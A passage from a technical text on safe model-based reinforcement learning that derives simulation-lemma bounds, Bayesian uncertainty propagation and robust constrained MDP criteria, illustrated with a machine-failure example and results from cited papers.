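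The lemma also holds with the model and the real system swapped, Ĉ − C = γ(I − γP)⁻¹(P̂ − P)Ĉ, which uses the real system's visits and the model's cost values. This form is easier to check against data, because after each real step an agent can compare the model's prediction of the next state's cost value with the model's cost value for the state that followed. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, prove a version for teams of agents that also learn the cost of each step. The gap is then the error in the predicted cost plus the error in the expected remaining cost, both averaged over the states that the real system visits. In the machine example, when the model's only error is in q, this check needs as many real steps as estimating q directly.

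### From exploration to safety

Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original simulation lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to work out how often an agent must visit a state before it can trust its estimates there and explore elsewhere. They assumed that every transition probability and expected reward in the model is within α of its true value. With N states, a horizon of T steps and a largest possible return G, the predicted value of any policy is within ε of its true value if α is of the order of (ε/(NTG))².

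The proof divides the possible histories into two groups. Histories that include a very unlikely transition contribute little to the value because they are rare. In the others, every transition has a reasonably large probability, so an error of α is small relative to that probability, and the combined error over T steps stays small. The square in the condition comes from the choice of cutoff between the groups. The matrix identity needs no cutoff and gives an error in value proportional to the error in the model.

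This greatly affects how much data is needed. Halving the permitted error in value, ε, requires sixteen times as many visits in Kearns and Singh's analysis, where the number of visits grows as 1/ε⁴, but four times as many samples for each state and action in Jamieson's, where the number of samples grows as 1/ε².

### A uniform bound

An agent cannot evaluate the lemma exactly because it does not know P. A bound requires only the discount factor, the largest cost of a single step, c_max, and the largest model error, ε_m. This error is the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the model's distribution of next states and the real one.

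Costs are never negative, so every cost value lies between 0 and c_max/(1−γ). In each state the model misplaces at most ε_m of probability, and moving that much from one next state to another changes the expected cost value by at most ε_m c_max/(1−γ). The inverse matrix adds up at most 1/(1−γ) discounted steps. So

|Ĉ − C| ≤ γ ε_m c_max / (1−γ)².

One factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because a single wrong next state may lead to the largest cost at every later step, and the other because the model can predict the wrong next state at every step.

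With γ = 0.9, a model error of 0.005 and a largest cost of 1 per step, the bound on the gap between predicted and true cost is 0.45, while the actual gap is 0.336. The bound is larger because it assumes that the discounted number of steps on which the error occurs is 10, when it is 8.81, and that the states the model confuses differ by 10 in expected discounted future cost, when they differ by 8.47.

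*A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states the bound with an extra factor of 2. That version allows rewards of either sign, which doubles the possible difference between two values.

The bound holds for all policies at once. A constrained learner needs this because it uses the model to choose its policy, so the choice depends on the model's errors. If the model underestimates the danger of a high-reward action, the optimiser will use that action more. A guarantee for one policy, fixed before anyone looked at the data, would not cover the policy the optimiser chooses.

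Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the standard bound counts some errors more than once. It assumes that the model can misplace a further ε_m of probability at every step. With an error of 0.005, this would leave the simulated and real machines with nothing in common after 200 steps. But a run that has already gone wrong cannot go wrong again for the first time, and the two state distributions still share at least 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%, of their probability. Lobel and Parr's bound, written for costs, is

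|Ĉ − C| ≤ c_max [ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε_m)) ],

or 0.431 in the example. No smaller bound is possible from the same three numbers. To see this, consider a machine that has already failed for good, and a model in which it repairs itself with probability 0.005 per step and never fails again. The true cost value is 10 and the predicted one 9.57.

The improvement is small at γ = 0.9 and large for discount factors near 1. At γ = 0.995, which the CPO experiments use, the same model error gives a standard bound of 199, while Lobel and Parr's bound is about 100. No cost value can exceed 200 at this discount factor.

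For a robot, total variation is often the wrong measure. Suppose a robot moves deterministically and a model predicts each position one millimetre too far to the left. Its total variation error is 1, as large as if it had put the robot in another room. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which takes account of how far the misplaced probability has to move. If the one-step error is Δ and the distance between two states can grow by at most a factor K per step, the error after n steps is at most

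Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

This stays bounded if K is below 1 and can grow exponentially if K is above 1.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) extended this approach in *On Training in Imagination* to agents that learn their rewards as well as their dynamics. An error in the learned reward, or equally in a learned cost, is multiplied by only one factor of 1/(1−γ), because it does not send the simulated run to the wrong states. They tested their bound on 525 simulated problems. It held in all of them, but the median gap was 29 times smaller than the bound on one set of problems and 286 times smaller on the other.

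### Running CPO inside a model

An operator who runs CPO entirely in a simulator obtains the current cost value, the advantages and the trust region from the model. The worst-case bound of Achiam and colleagues then limits the new policy's cost in the model, and the simulation lemma limits how far the real cost can differ from it. Adding the two gives

C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε̂ / (1−γ)² + γ ε_m c_max / (1−γ)²,

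where δ and ε̂ are the trust region size and the advantage term from CPO's own bound, with ε̂ calculated in the model.

For the first update from half-and-half running, with δ = 0.01 and a model whose failure probabilities may be wrong by 0.005, the policy-change term is about 0.08 and the model-error term is 0.45. The cost value is therefore guaranteed to be at most 1.93, and most of the excess over 1.4 comes from model error.

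The operator can shrink the policy-change term without new data by changing the policy less at each update. Simulated runs reduce the random error in the estimated costs and advantages, which the bound ignores, but only real transitions can reduce ε_m. With 1,000 real working steps, the standard error of the machine's estimated failure probability is about 0.004, which corresponds to about 0.35 in the bound. With 100,000 such steps, the corresponding amount in the bound falls to 0.035.

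The real transitions also have to cover every state and action, because ε_m is a maximum over all of them. A single action the agent has never tried can keep ε_m close to 1, which makes the model-error term about 90 even though the machine's cost value cannot exceed 10.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a later form of the lemma that addresses this problem. It replaces the maximum model error with the average over the data, which is close to what training minimises, and adds a term for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Small policy steps then also help to control the model error, provided the agent keeps collecting real data as the policy changes.

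### Measuring the cost and modelling the change

The operator can also combine measurement with simulation. Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, take the current policy's true cost value as known and use the model only to predict the change. Let Â be the cost advantage in the model, ε_π the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies, and Δ the largest value of |c + γĈ(s′) − Ĉ(s)| over all transitions. Their bound is

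C(π′) ≤ C(π) + E[Â] / (1−γ) + (4Δ/(1−γ)) × [ ε_π ε_m + γ(ε_π² + 2ε_π ε_m)/(1−γ) ],

with states drawn from the model's runs of the old policy and actions from the new one.

Every term in the square brackets contains ε_π, so if the policy does not change, the penalty is zero, however bad the model is. In the machine example, the operator would see the breach at once from a measured cost value of 1.525, but would miss it with a purely simulated value. The drawback is that the operator has to keep measuring on the real machine, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

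The bound is of little use as a numerical guarantee. For the machine update above, the penalty is about 18, nearly twice the cost value of a machine that has already failed. Zanger and colleagues recognise that the maxima are impossible to compute and would make the updates too cautious, so their algorithm, CMBPO, limits averages instead.

CMBPO trains an ensemble of seven neural networks, each of which predicts a normal distribution for the next state. It cannot calculate the difference between the model and reality, so it substitutes the networks' disagreement, measured as the average KL divergence between pairs of them. This disagreement determines how far CMBPO relies on the model. The measure misses mistakes that the networks share.

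One rule stops each simulated run once the disagreement accumulated along it reaches a threshold. Every run starts from a state the robot has visited. Longer runs compound the model's errors, but shorter runs rely more on the learned value function to estimate what happens afterwards, and that estimate can also be wrong.

The other rule sets the share α of real data in each training batch so that (1−α) times the average disagreement stays below a fixed level. If a batch starts with 40% real data and the disagreement doubles, the share has to rise to 70%. The larger share of real data reduces the effect of the model's errors on training but does not correct them.

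Zanger and colleagues tested CMBPO on three simulated tasks: an ant that had to keep away from walls, a half-cheetah that had to keep its distance from a moving object, and the ant's Circle task from the CPO experiments. They compared it with CPO and Lagrangian versions of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO keeps updates small by clipping the ratio of new to old action probabilities. The table gives the total cost, in thousands, that each algorithm incurred before it produced a policy within the limit at a set level of reward.

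| Task | CMBPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant and walls | 18 | 527 | 385 | 422 |
| Half-cheetah and moving object | 58 | 100 | 223 | 515 |
| Ant in a circle | 107 | 2,395 | 1,576 | 1,548 |

CMBPO needed 10 to 20 times fewer real samples than the model-free methods. It kept to the limit slightly less consistently during training, which Zanger and colleagues attribute to poor advantage estimates in the early phases. Its total safety cost was lower mainly because training was much shorter. An operator who cares about accumulated damage would prefer CMBPO, but one who needs every policy to meet the limit might not.

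The value estimates often deteriorated, sometimes permanently, when a fixed schedule replaced the adaptive run lengths. The benefit of adaptive mixing was less clear. The experiments used only four random seeds for CMBPO and two for the other methods. In preliminary tests, CMBPO did poorly on Safety Gym, a standard set of navigation tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

### Short simulations and a stricter limit

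*Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm* (Jayant and Bhatnagar, 2022) combines an ensemble of networks with the Lagrangian version of PPO. At each simulated step, the algorithm picks one of the networks at random to predict the next state. It keeps training the policy on the same ensemble as long as the latest update raised the reward in a large enough share of the networks. Otherwise, it collects new real data and retrains the networks.

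They also kept simulated runs short to prevent errors from accumulating, and noticed that this creates a problem specific to constraints. A short run leaves out later costs, so the predicted total is too low. For example, a ten-step simulation of the half-and-half machine includes only 0.34 of the total cost of 1.189. Even if the model used the true failure probability of 0.02, the ten-step cost would be 0.45, and the operator would see no conflict with a limit of 1.4.

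Jayant and Bhatnagar found that reducing the limit in proportion to the length of the run still led to violations, because the costs in the simulated steps were inaccurate. They therefore multiplied the limit by a factor β, chosen by experiment. A smaller β reduced the cost, but a very small one also reduced the reward considerably. The factor has to cover both the missing steps and the model error, which the method does not separate.

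Jayant and Bhatnagar tested their algorithm on two Safety Gym tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. They raised the number of hazards from 10 to 15 and gave the agent a description of the state that made the dynamics easier to learn. Over eight random seeds, the algorithm reached the reward of model-free PPO-Lagrangian in 450,000 real steps, while PPO-Lagrangian needed about 2 million. It met the cost limit on both tasks and reduced the total number of hazard violations by about 60%. The model was harder to learn for a robot with more joints. Jayant and Bhatnagar point out that a cautious agent explores less, so it gets less varied data from the same number of steps.

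In more recent work, Shmueli and Shperberg train teams of agents almost entirely in a learned simulator, but they adjust the Lagrange multiplier using the cost measured in real episodes. If the simulator underestimated every cost by half, the multiplier would rise until the measured cost came down. They considered a safety margin based on the model error but rejected it because they could not get useful estimates of the required error bounds from the training data.

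They tested their method on simulated battles in the game StarCraft, where the cost is the loss of the team's own units. In the median case, the stronger of two model-free methods needed 10 to 20 times as many real interactions to match their method's cost and win rate. Yet their method met only 5 of the 12 limits that allowed some casualties, and no method met a limit of zero. Controlled experiments on one battle task and one robot task suggested that the learned cost estimates were not the main obstacle. On the robot task, the multiplier rose too slowly to meet a tight limit, although a fixed multiplier of 1 met it with the same reward.

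## Averaging over plausible models and measuring the spread

The error bounds in the previous section depend on the largest error the model might contain, which an operator usually cannot know. A Bayesian agent instead uses the data to work out how probable each possible model is. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over dynamics models chosen before it sees any data. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior by multiplying each model's prior probability by the probability of the observed transitions under that model, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

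Each model in the posterior implies a cost value for a given policy, so a distribution over models produces a distribution over cost values. The operator can use the spread of that distribution to set the safety margin.

### From a log of failures to a range of costs

The fleet log has 15 failures in 1,000 working steps under the half-and-half policy. If the operator starts by treating all values of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the posterior for q has a mean of 0.016 and a standard deviation of 0.004. The cost value then has a mean of 1.25, a standard deviation of 0.27, and about a 28% probability of exceeding the limit of 1.4.

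For problems with finitely many states, the usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution for each state and action, which the agent updates by counting. Each possible next state starts with a small count, which increases by 1 whenever the agent observes that transition. *EUBRL* (2025) measures the remaining uncertainty about an action by the sum of the posterior variances of its transition probabilities, and proves that after n observations this sum falls at least as fast as 1/n and at most as fast as 1/n². Neural networks have no such simple formula for the posterior, so most methods use an ensemble of networks instead. How well an ensemble approximates the posterior is a separate question.

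A simpler posterior is enough to compare the methods. Suppose the machine contains a part from one of two equally likely suppliers, and nobody recorded which. Under the half-and-half policy, q is 0.01 with one part and 0.02 with the other. The cost value is therefore either 0.826 or 1.525, with a mean of 1.176 and a standard deviation of 0.350. The policy breaks the limit with probability one half.

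The mean of the cost values differs slightly from the cost value of the mean model. The mean model, with q = 0.015, has a cost value of 1.189, which would be the right average if somebody swapped the part at random before every step. Confusing the two has a much larger effect on the spread.

### Adding up uncertainty one step at a time

An operator with two models can solve both and compare the answers, but doing this for a large posterior takes a lot of computation because each model has its own cost values. The uncertainty Bellman equation (UBE) avoids this by computing a variance with a single recursion, just as the ordinary Bellman equation computes a cost value.

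Let P be one plausible model, with P(s′ | s) the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy, and let C_P be the policy's cost value in that model. Write P̄ and C̄ for the posterior averages of P and C_P. The derivation needs two assumptions. The posterior has to treat the transition probabilities of different states as independent, and the agent must never visit a state twice in one episode. The cost value of the next state then depends only on states further ahead, so it is independent of the transition probabilities of the present state. The difference between one model's cost value and the average splits into

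C_P(s) − C̄(s) = γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̄(s′ | s)] C̄(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) [C_P(s′) − C̄(s′)],

where both sums run over next states. The first sum comes from uncertainty about the next transition and the second from uncertainty about everything after it. Under the two assumptions the sums are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The variance of the first sum, without the factor γ, is the local uncertainty

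w(s) = Var[ Σ P(s′ | s) C̄(s′) ],

with the variance taken over the posterior. For the second sum, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so its variance is at most the average variance at the next state. The solution W of

W(s) = γ² w(s) + γ² Σ P̄(s′ | s) W(s′)

is therefore an upper bound on the variance of the cost value. Zhou, Li and Wang (2019), in *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization*, proved this bound for rewards over a fixed number of steps.

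The original UBE, which O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, introduced, has the same form but a larger local term,

Q_max² Σ Var[P(s′ | s)] / P̄(s′ | s),

where Q_max is the largest possible value. One can compute this term from the transition probabilities alone. The price is that it takes no account of which states the model confuses, so an error that affects only the machine's indicator light counts as much as an error about failures.

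Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, removed the remaining slack. The inequality in the second sum loses exactly

g(s) = E[ Var_P( C_P(s′) − C̄(s′) ) ],

where Var_P is the variance over next states drawn from model P and E is the average over the posterior. If u(s) = w(s) − g(s) replaces w(s), the solution U of the recursion equals the posterior variance. They write the new local term as

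u(s) = Var_P̄[ C̄(s′) ] − E[ Var_P( C_P(s′) ) ].

The first part is the total uncertainty about the next state's cost value, including randomness in the transition. The second is the randomness within each plausible model, averaged across those models. If only one model is plausible, the two are equal and u is zero.

### Why the local term can be negative

Oddly, u can be negative, even though a variance cannot. Luis and colleagues give a small example where this happens. From the starting state, the process moves to a second state with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.6. The second state's value is also uncertain, with a variance of 25. The earlier recursion gives an upper bound of 21.3 on the variance at the starting state, about 36% above the true value of 15.7.

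The excess arises because the recursion multiplies the variance of 25 by the average probability of reaching the second state, 0.65, and so passes back 16.25. But the value of the starting state contains the uncertain quantity multiplied by the transition probability, so the variance of that product involves the square of the probability. The average square is 0.425, so the correct contribution is only 10.6, which is 5.6 less than the recursion passes back. Uncertainty about the transition itself adds only 5.0, so the local term must be −0.6 for the total to be correct. With deterministic transitions and a deterministic policy, the bound of Zhou and colleagues is already exact.

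### An unknown that stays the same

The machine violates one of the assumptions, because a working machine returns to the working state at nearly every step. The table shows the results when the operator applies the recursions anyway. The last column is a pessimistic cost value, the posterior mean plus two standard deviations, which the operator compares with the limit of 1.4.

| Calculation | Local term | Standard deviation | Mean plus two deviations |
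|---|---|---|---|
| Solving both models | – | 0.350 | 1.875 |
| O'Donoghue and colleagues | 0.169 | 0.823 | 2.822 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.0019 | 0.088 | 1.352 |

The recursion of Zhou and colleagues is supposed to give an upper bound, but here it gives a quarter of the true standard deviation, so the operator accepts a policy that has an even chance of breaking the limit. With the original UBE, the operator would reject the policy, but only because the UBE's local term is so loose.

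The small figure would be nearly right for a machine fitted with a newly drawn part before every step. The errors of different steps would then partly cancel, and the standard deviation would be 0.086. The real machine keeps the same part, so the same error recurs at every step. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, call the unknown model static if it is drawn once and resampled if it is drawn again at each step. The distinction matters more as the discount factor rises. At 0.995, the recursion understates the real machine's standard deviation by a factor of about eight.

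The standard remedy for repeated visits, described by O'Donoghue and colleagues, is to replace each state with one copy for each time step, so that "working at step 3" and "working at step 4" become different states. No episode then visits any state twice. But the copies all share one unknown q, so different states are no longer independent under the posterior, which violates the other assumption. An operator who gives each copy its own independent q gets the answer for the machine with the changing part.

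Simulations can contain the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues observe that the independence assumption matches a common way of using ensembles, in which the simulator picks a new network at each step. Jayant and Bhatnagar's constrained algorithm does this. For the machine, such a simulator would switch between the good part and the bad part within each run and would almost never produce a long run with the bad part throughout.

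The exact equation of Luis and colleagues is harder to judge because its two forms no longer agree. The algebra that connects them relies on the independence that the machine lacks. Computing u as total uncertainty minus average randomness gives a standard deviation of 0.347, very close to the true value. This form uses each model's own cost value, so it retains the connection between a high q and a high cost, and the terms that the assumptions remove happen almost to cancel in this example. In their experiments, however, Luis and colleagues compute u as w − g. That form gives a standard deviation of 0.024 and a pessimistic cost value of 1.223, which is even lower than the bound it was meant to tighten.

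O'Donoghue and colleagues had a good reason to add variances. Many exploration methods add up standard deviations, which overstates the uncertainty when errors are independent. Over a chain of ten steps with equal independent errors, the sum of the standard deviations is √10, or about 3.2, times too large. But when all the steps share one error, standard deviations do add. For the two-part machine, the recursion

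S(s) = γ √w(s) + γ Σ P̄(s′ | s) S(s′)

gives exactly 0.350. What looks like excessive caution under one assumption is the right answer under the other.

Much of this literature focuses on exploration, where underestimating uncertainty only makes the agent explore less. O'Donoghue and colleagues used their UBE to direct an agent towards uncertain actions, which improved on random exploration in 51 of 57 Atari games. When there is a cost limit, underestimating uncertainty can cause an unsafe policy to be accepted.

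### QU-SAC

Luis and colleagues turned the theory into an algorithm for robots, Q-Uncertainty Soft Actor-Critic, or QU-SAC. It trains five neural networks as an approximate posterior over dynamics models. Each network generates its own simulated runs, and a separate critic (a network that estimates values) learns from the runs of each one. A further network, the U-net, learns the variance from runs that switch between models. The policy then maximises

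mean value + λ √U,

where a positive λ makes the agent seek out uncertain actions and a negative λ makes it avoid them. For a cost limit, the corresponding rule would be to keep the mean cost value plus a multiple of √U below d, though the experiments include no such limit.

Luis and colleagues train the U-net on the variance between the critics' predictions instead of the theoretical local term. That term was often only about 0.001, even when the critics disagreed strongly, and the U-net had trouble learning from such small numbers. In the machine example, a critic that learns from one model throughout would find the cost value for one part, so the variance between critics would be 0.122, which is already the correct answer. The U-net then adds this variance up over future steps as if it were a one-step uncertainty and gets a standard deviation of 0.700, twice the true figure, which is safe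 but wasteful. An operator with enough critics could use their disagreement directly.

In the online experiments, the agent had to find rare rewards. Luis and colleagues used six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems, and added a small penalty for large actions, which discourages exploration. After 500,000 steps, QU-SAC with the propagated variance performed best on four of the six. Its advantage was clearest in the pendulum swing-up task, where agents that maximised the mean value did not explore enough to find the reward, and agents that used the critics' disagreement directly found it with only some random seeds.

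Luis and colleagues also tested the exact equation on small grid worlds, where it led to less regret (reward lost compared with the best policy) than the bound of Zhou and colleagues. One of these worlds, a set of seven connected rooms, violates the method's assumptions by letting the agent return to earlier states, so the method can work well for exploration even when those assumptions fail. In that world, Luis and colleagues replaced negative local terms with zero, because the recursion can otherwise produce negative variances.

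The offline experiments are closer to the safety problem, because the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot correct its mistakes by trial and error. Luis and colleagues used 12 datasets from three simulated robots in the D4RL benchmark and set λ to −1. They also varied the number of critics per dynamics model, since taking the lower of two critics' estimates also makes the value estimates more conservative. The table gives average scores.

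| Measure of uncertainty | One critic per model | Two critics per model |
|---|---|---|
| None (mean value only) | 48.8 | 70.7 |
| Disagreement between critics | 55.8 | 72.7 |
| QU-SAC's propagated variance | 70.4 | 70.2 |

Propagating the variance helped greatly when it was the main source of caution. With two critics per model it gave no advantage, and using the mean value scored slightly higher. Luis and colleagues suspect that λ = −1 was too strong when combined with the second critic. CBOP, a more specialised offline method, averaged 79.3 on the same datasets. These scores measure reward, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the method would keep a cost within its limit.

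### LAMBDA

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduces LAMBDA, which does have a cost limit and does not use variances. LAMBDA draws five models from an approximate posterior, simulates the same policy from the same starting state in each, and estimates the total reward and total cost. It uses the largest of the five rewards and the largest of the five costs. The high reward estimate encourages the agent to try promising behaviour with uncertain results, while the high cost estimate guards against underestimating the cost.

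For the half-and-half machine, the largest reward value comes from the good part (11.47) and the largest cost value from the bad part (1.525). No real machine has both values, but combining them does what the operator wants. Since LAMBDA keeps one model throughout a simulated run, an error can recur at every step, as it does in reality. The protection is weaker for costs beyond the end of the run, because a single critic shared by all five models estimates them.

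Five draws are enough to find a reasonably likely danger, with a 97% chance that at least one draw is the dangerous model. But if that model had a posterior probability of only 4%, all five draws would miss it 82% of the time. LAMBDA draws new models at every update, so it would eventually draw the dangerous one, but the cost limit would not account for it in most updates.

LAMBDA's dynamics model is a large neural network that predicts the future from camera images. Training several such networks would take a lot of memory, so As and colleagues use SWAG, which trains one network and fits a normal distribution to the weights it passes through late in training. Each draw from this distribution is a complete new model. LAMBDA trains the policy by differentiating through the simulated runs and enforces the cost limit with an augmented Lagrangian, which is the Lagrangian of the first section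 plus a penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost.

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated robot sees through its own camera and has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. The limit was a total cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. LAMBDA trained for one or two million steps, while the model-free methods, including CPO, had 10 million steps on most tasks and 100 million on the hardest. By the end of training, LAMBDA was the only method that met the limit on all six tasks. CPO earned similar rewards on some of them but exceeded the limit on every one. LAMBDA's one clear failure was that it never learned to push the box to the goal, which As and colleagues attribute to the robot's restricted view.

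As and colleagues also replaced the largest estimates with averages over the five models. The resulting policies were less safe and earned less reward, which supports using the spread as well as the mean. But LAMBDA's average cost per step during training was no lower than the model-free methods'. It learned to be safe partly by having accidents, and they leave safety during learning as an open problem.

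Posterior sampling has given stronger theoretical guarantees on finite problems. *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws a single model and solves the linear programme for it. If no policy meets the limit in that model, the agent moves towards states it needs to learn about. A single draw gives no protection at the start, because it would show the operator the good part half the time. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) gives an algorithm whose expected total violation stays below a constant however many episodes it runs. That limits the accumulated damage, but a constant greater than zero still permits some unsafe episodes.

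*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws 30 models from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. Thirty draws would include a model with a 4% probability about 71% of the time. The method separates exploration from safety by adding a second constraint, which requires the agent to visit places where the models are uncertain. In theory, a badly chosen threshold for this constraint does not make the agent unsafe. In the experiments, too high a threshold made the constraint impossible to meet early on, so the algorithm switched it off and the agent performed worse.

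### Which number to compare with the limit

Even an operator who knows the whole posterior distribution of the cost value must reduce it to a single number to compare it with d. The table uses two posteriors to show how much the choice of number matters. The first is for the machine with two equally likely parts. In the second, q has a 96% chance of being 0.01 and a 4% chance of being 0.2 because of a serious defect, which raises the cost value to 6.43.

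| Criterion | Two equally likely parts | Rare serious defect |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.176 | 1.050 |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 1.875 | 3.246 |
| 95% quantile | 1.525 | 0.826 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 1.525 | 5.308 |
| Probability of exceeding 1.4 | 50% | 4% |

Both policies satisfy the constraint on mean cost. The mean is a reasonable criterion for an operator who runs a large fleet with independently chosen parts and cares only about the fleet's total cost. For a single machine, a policy that is likely to breach the limit can still pass if its cost under the other plausible models is low enough.

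Adding a multiple of the standard deviation is convenient because a recursion can supply the variance, but the probability of exceeding the resulting value depends on the distribution. If the cost value is normally distributed, it has a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard deviations above its mean. O'Donoghue and colleagues justify a normal approximation by noting that posteriors usually become close to normal as data accumulate, but this justification is weak when there is little data. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022), which uses a UBE to guide exploration in tree search, avoids the assumption by multiplying the standard deviation by 1/√δ for an error probability of δ. For an error probability of 5%, the multiple is about 4.5. This would give the two-part machine a pessimistic cost value of 2.74, well above the worst value it can have.

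A quantile is the most direct way to answer the operator's question, because requiring the 95% quantile to be at most d is the same as requiring the policy to meet the limit with posterior probability at least 95%. Delage and Mannor studied this percentile criterion for rewards, and the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out their results. Finding the best policy under the criterion is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for every case is unlikely to exist. Delage and Mannor propose an easier objective whose solution is within order 1/√(εN) of the best, where ε is the permitted probability of failure and N is the number of observations of the least-tried action. This guarantee is therefore weakest when the operator wants high confidence about an action with little data.

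A quantile also ignores how bad things are beyond it. In the table it accepts the machine with the rare defect, since the probability of a breach is below 5%, even though the cost would then be more than four times the limit. The average over the worst 5% of the posterior, called the conditional value at risk or CVaR, does take the size of the breach into account and rejects the policy. As the required confidence approaches 100%, the quantile becomes the worst case over all plausible models, as *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) observes. (All of this concerns ignorance about the model. One can apply the same measures to the randomness of a single run, which is a different question.)

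Benyamine and colleagues prove that quantiles and CVaR cannot, in general, be calculated one step at a time with a Bellman equation, whether the unknown model is static or redrawn at each step. They consider risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the value and never fall when every outcome rises. If the model is static, the only such measures that obey a Bellman equation in general are the worst case and the best case. If the model is redrawn at each step, the mean does too. Because the mean does not obey one for a static model, the machine's recursion gave 1.189 when the average cost value was 1.176.

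The other criteria can still be useful despite the theorem. An algorithm can improve a policy by following the gradient of the criterion directly, or it can add information to the state. The added information can be valuable too. If the two-part machine has worked for 100 steps, the probability that it contains the good part has risen from 50% to 73%, and an operator could reasonably run it faster. A policy that depends only on whether the machine works cannot use this information. In principle, an algorithm can include the whole posterior in the state and plan for how it will change, but O'Donoghue and colleagues note that this is intractable even for very small problems.

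Recent work takes a less ambitious approach, in which the agent applies a risk measure to its current posterior and reapplies it after collecting more data. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) uses a quantile as the risk measure for rewards. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) allows any loss that is a convex function of the occupancy measure, so the operator can use one risk measure to account for uncertainty about the model and use the loss to specify what they want from the policy.

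## Meeting the limit for every model in a set

An operator who does not want to rely on posterior probabilities can require the policy to meet the limit under every plausible model. The operator then only has to say which models are plausible, and a policy passes if it meets the limit under the worst of them. The worst case is also convenient to compute, because it is one of the few criteria that Benyamine and colleagues found to obey a Bellman equation when the model is unknown but fixed.

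Let 𝒫 be the uncertainty set, and let V_P(π) and C_P(π) be the reward and cost values of policy π under model P. The robust CMDP is the problem

maximise min V_P(π) over all policies π, subject to max C_P(π) ≤ d,

where the minimum and the maximum run over the models P in 𝒫. The maximum is the robust cost value. (Several of the papers below constrain a utility from below instead of a cost from above. Changing the sign turns one into the other, and the worst model for a utility is the one that yields the least of it.)

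Suppose each of the machine's two failure probabilities may be off by up to 0.005. A slow step fails with a probability between 0.005 and 0.015, and a fast step with a probability between 0.015 and 0.025. For the half-and-half policy, q lies between 0.01 and 0.02, and its robust cost value is exactly 1.525, so the operator rejects it. The best policy that passes runs fast on 31% of steps, compared with 81% when the probabilities are known. The 31% policy has a cost value of 1.4 if both probabilities are at their upper ends and 1.05 if the nominal model is right.

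### Choosing the worst model state by state

Finding the worst model is easy for the machine but can be very hard in general, because a model that is bad in one state may have to be good in another. The usual way out is to assume that the set is rectangular. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, every state and action has its own set 𝒫(s, a) of plausible next-state distributions, and any combination of choices from these sets is a plausible model. Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 how to compute the worst case under this assumption. For the cost value of a fixed policy, the recursion is

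C(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ c(s, a) + γ max Σ P(s′ | s, a) C(s′) ],

where the outer sum runs over actions, the inner sum over next states, and the maximum over the distributions in 𝒫(s, a). It is the ordinary Bellman equation with a small maximisation inside. Applying it repeatedly shrinks the remaining error by at least a factor of γ each time.

For the half-and-half machine the recursion becomes

C(working) = γ max [ 10q + (1−q) C(working) ], with q between 0.01 and 0.02.

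A failed machine always has the higher cost value, so the maximum is at q = 0.02 and the answer is 1.525. The robust recursion uses the same q at every step, unlike the variance recursions of the previous section. This matches the real machine, which keeps the same part. The recursion could use a different model at each visit to a state, but *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves that one unchanging model attains the worst case for any fixed policy, provided the sets are rectangular, compact and convex.

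### How large to make the set

Most papers centre the set on the nominal model P̂ and include every distribution within some distance of it. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) lists total variation, the χ² distance and KL divergence as popular choices of distance. The radius is usually an input to the algorithm, so the operator has to derive it from the data.

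When only one probability is unknown, elementary statistics is enough to build the set from data. The fleet log has 15 failures in 1,000 working steps, which gives an estimate of 0.015 with a standard error of 0.0038. Two standard errors either way give a set from 0.0073 to 0.0227, which should contain the true q about 95% of the time. The robust cost value for this set is 1.70. The set from 0.01 to 0.02 would require about 2,400 steps. With 100,000 steps and the same failure rate, the robust cost value falls to 1.24, and the half-and-half policy meets the limit.

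With many states and actions, all the sets have to contain the truth at once. If there are 100 independent estimates and each set has a 95% chance of containing the truth, the chance that they all do is below 1%. To raise that chance to 95%, the operator has to widen each set from two standard errors to about 3.5.

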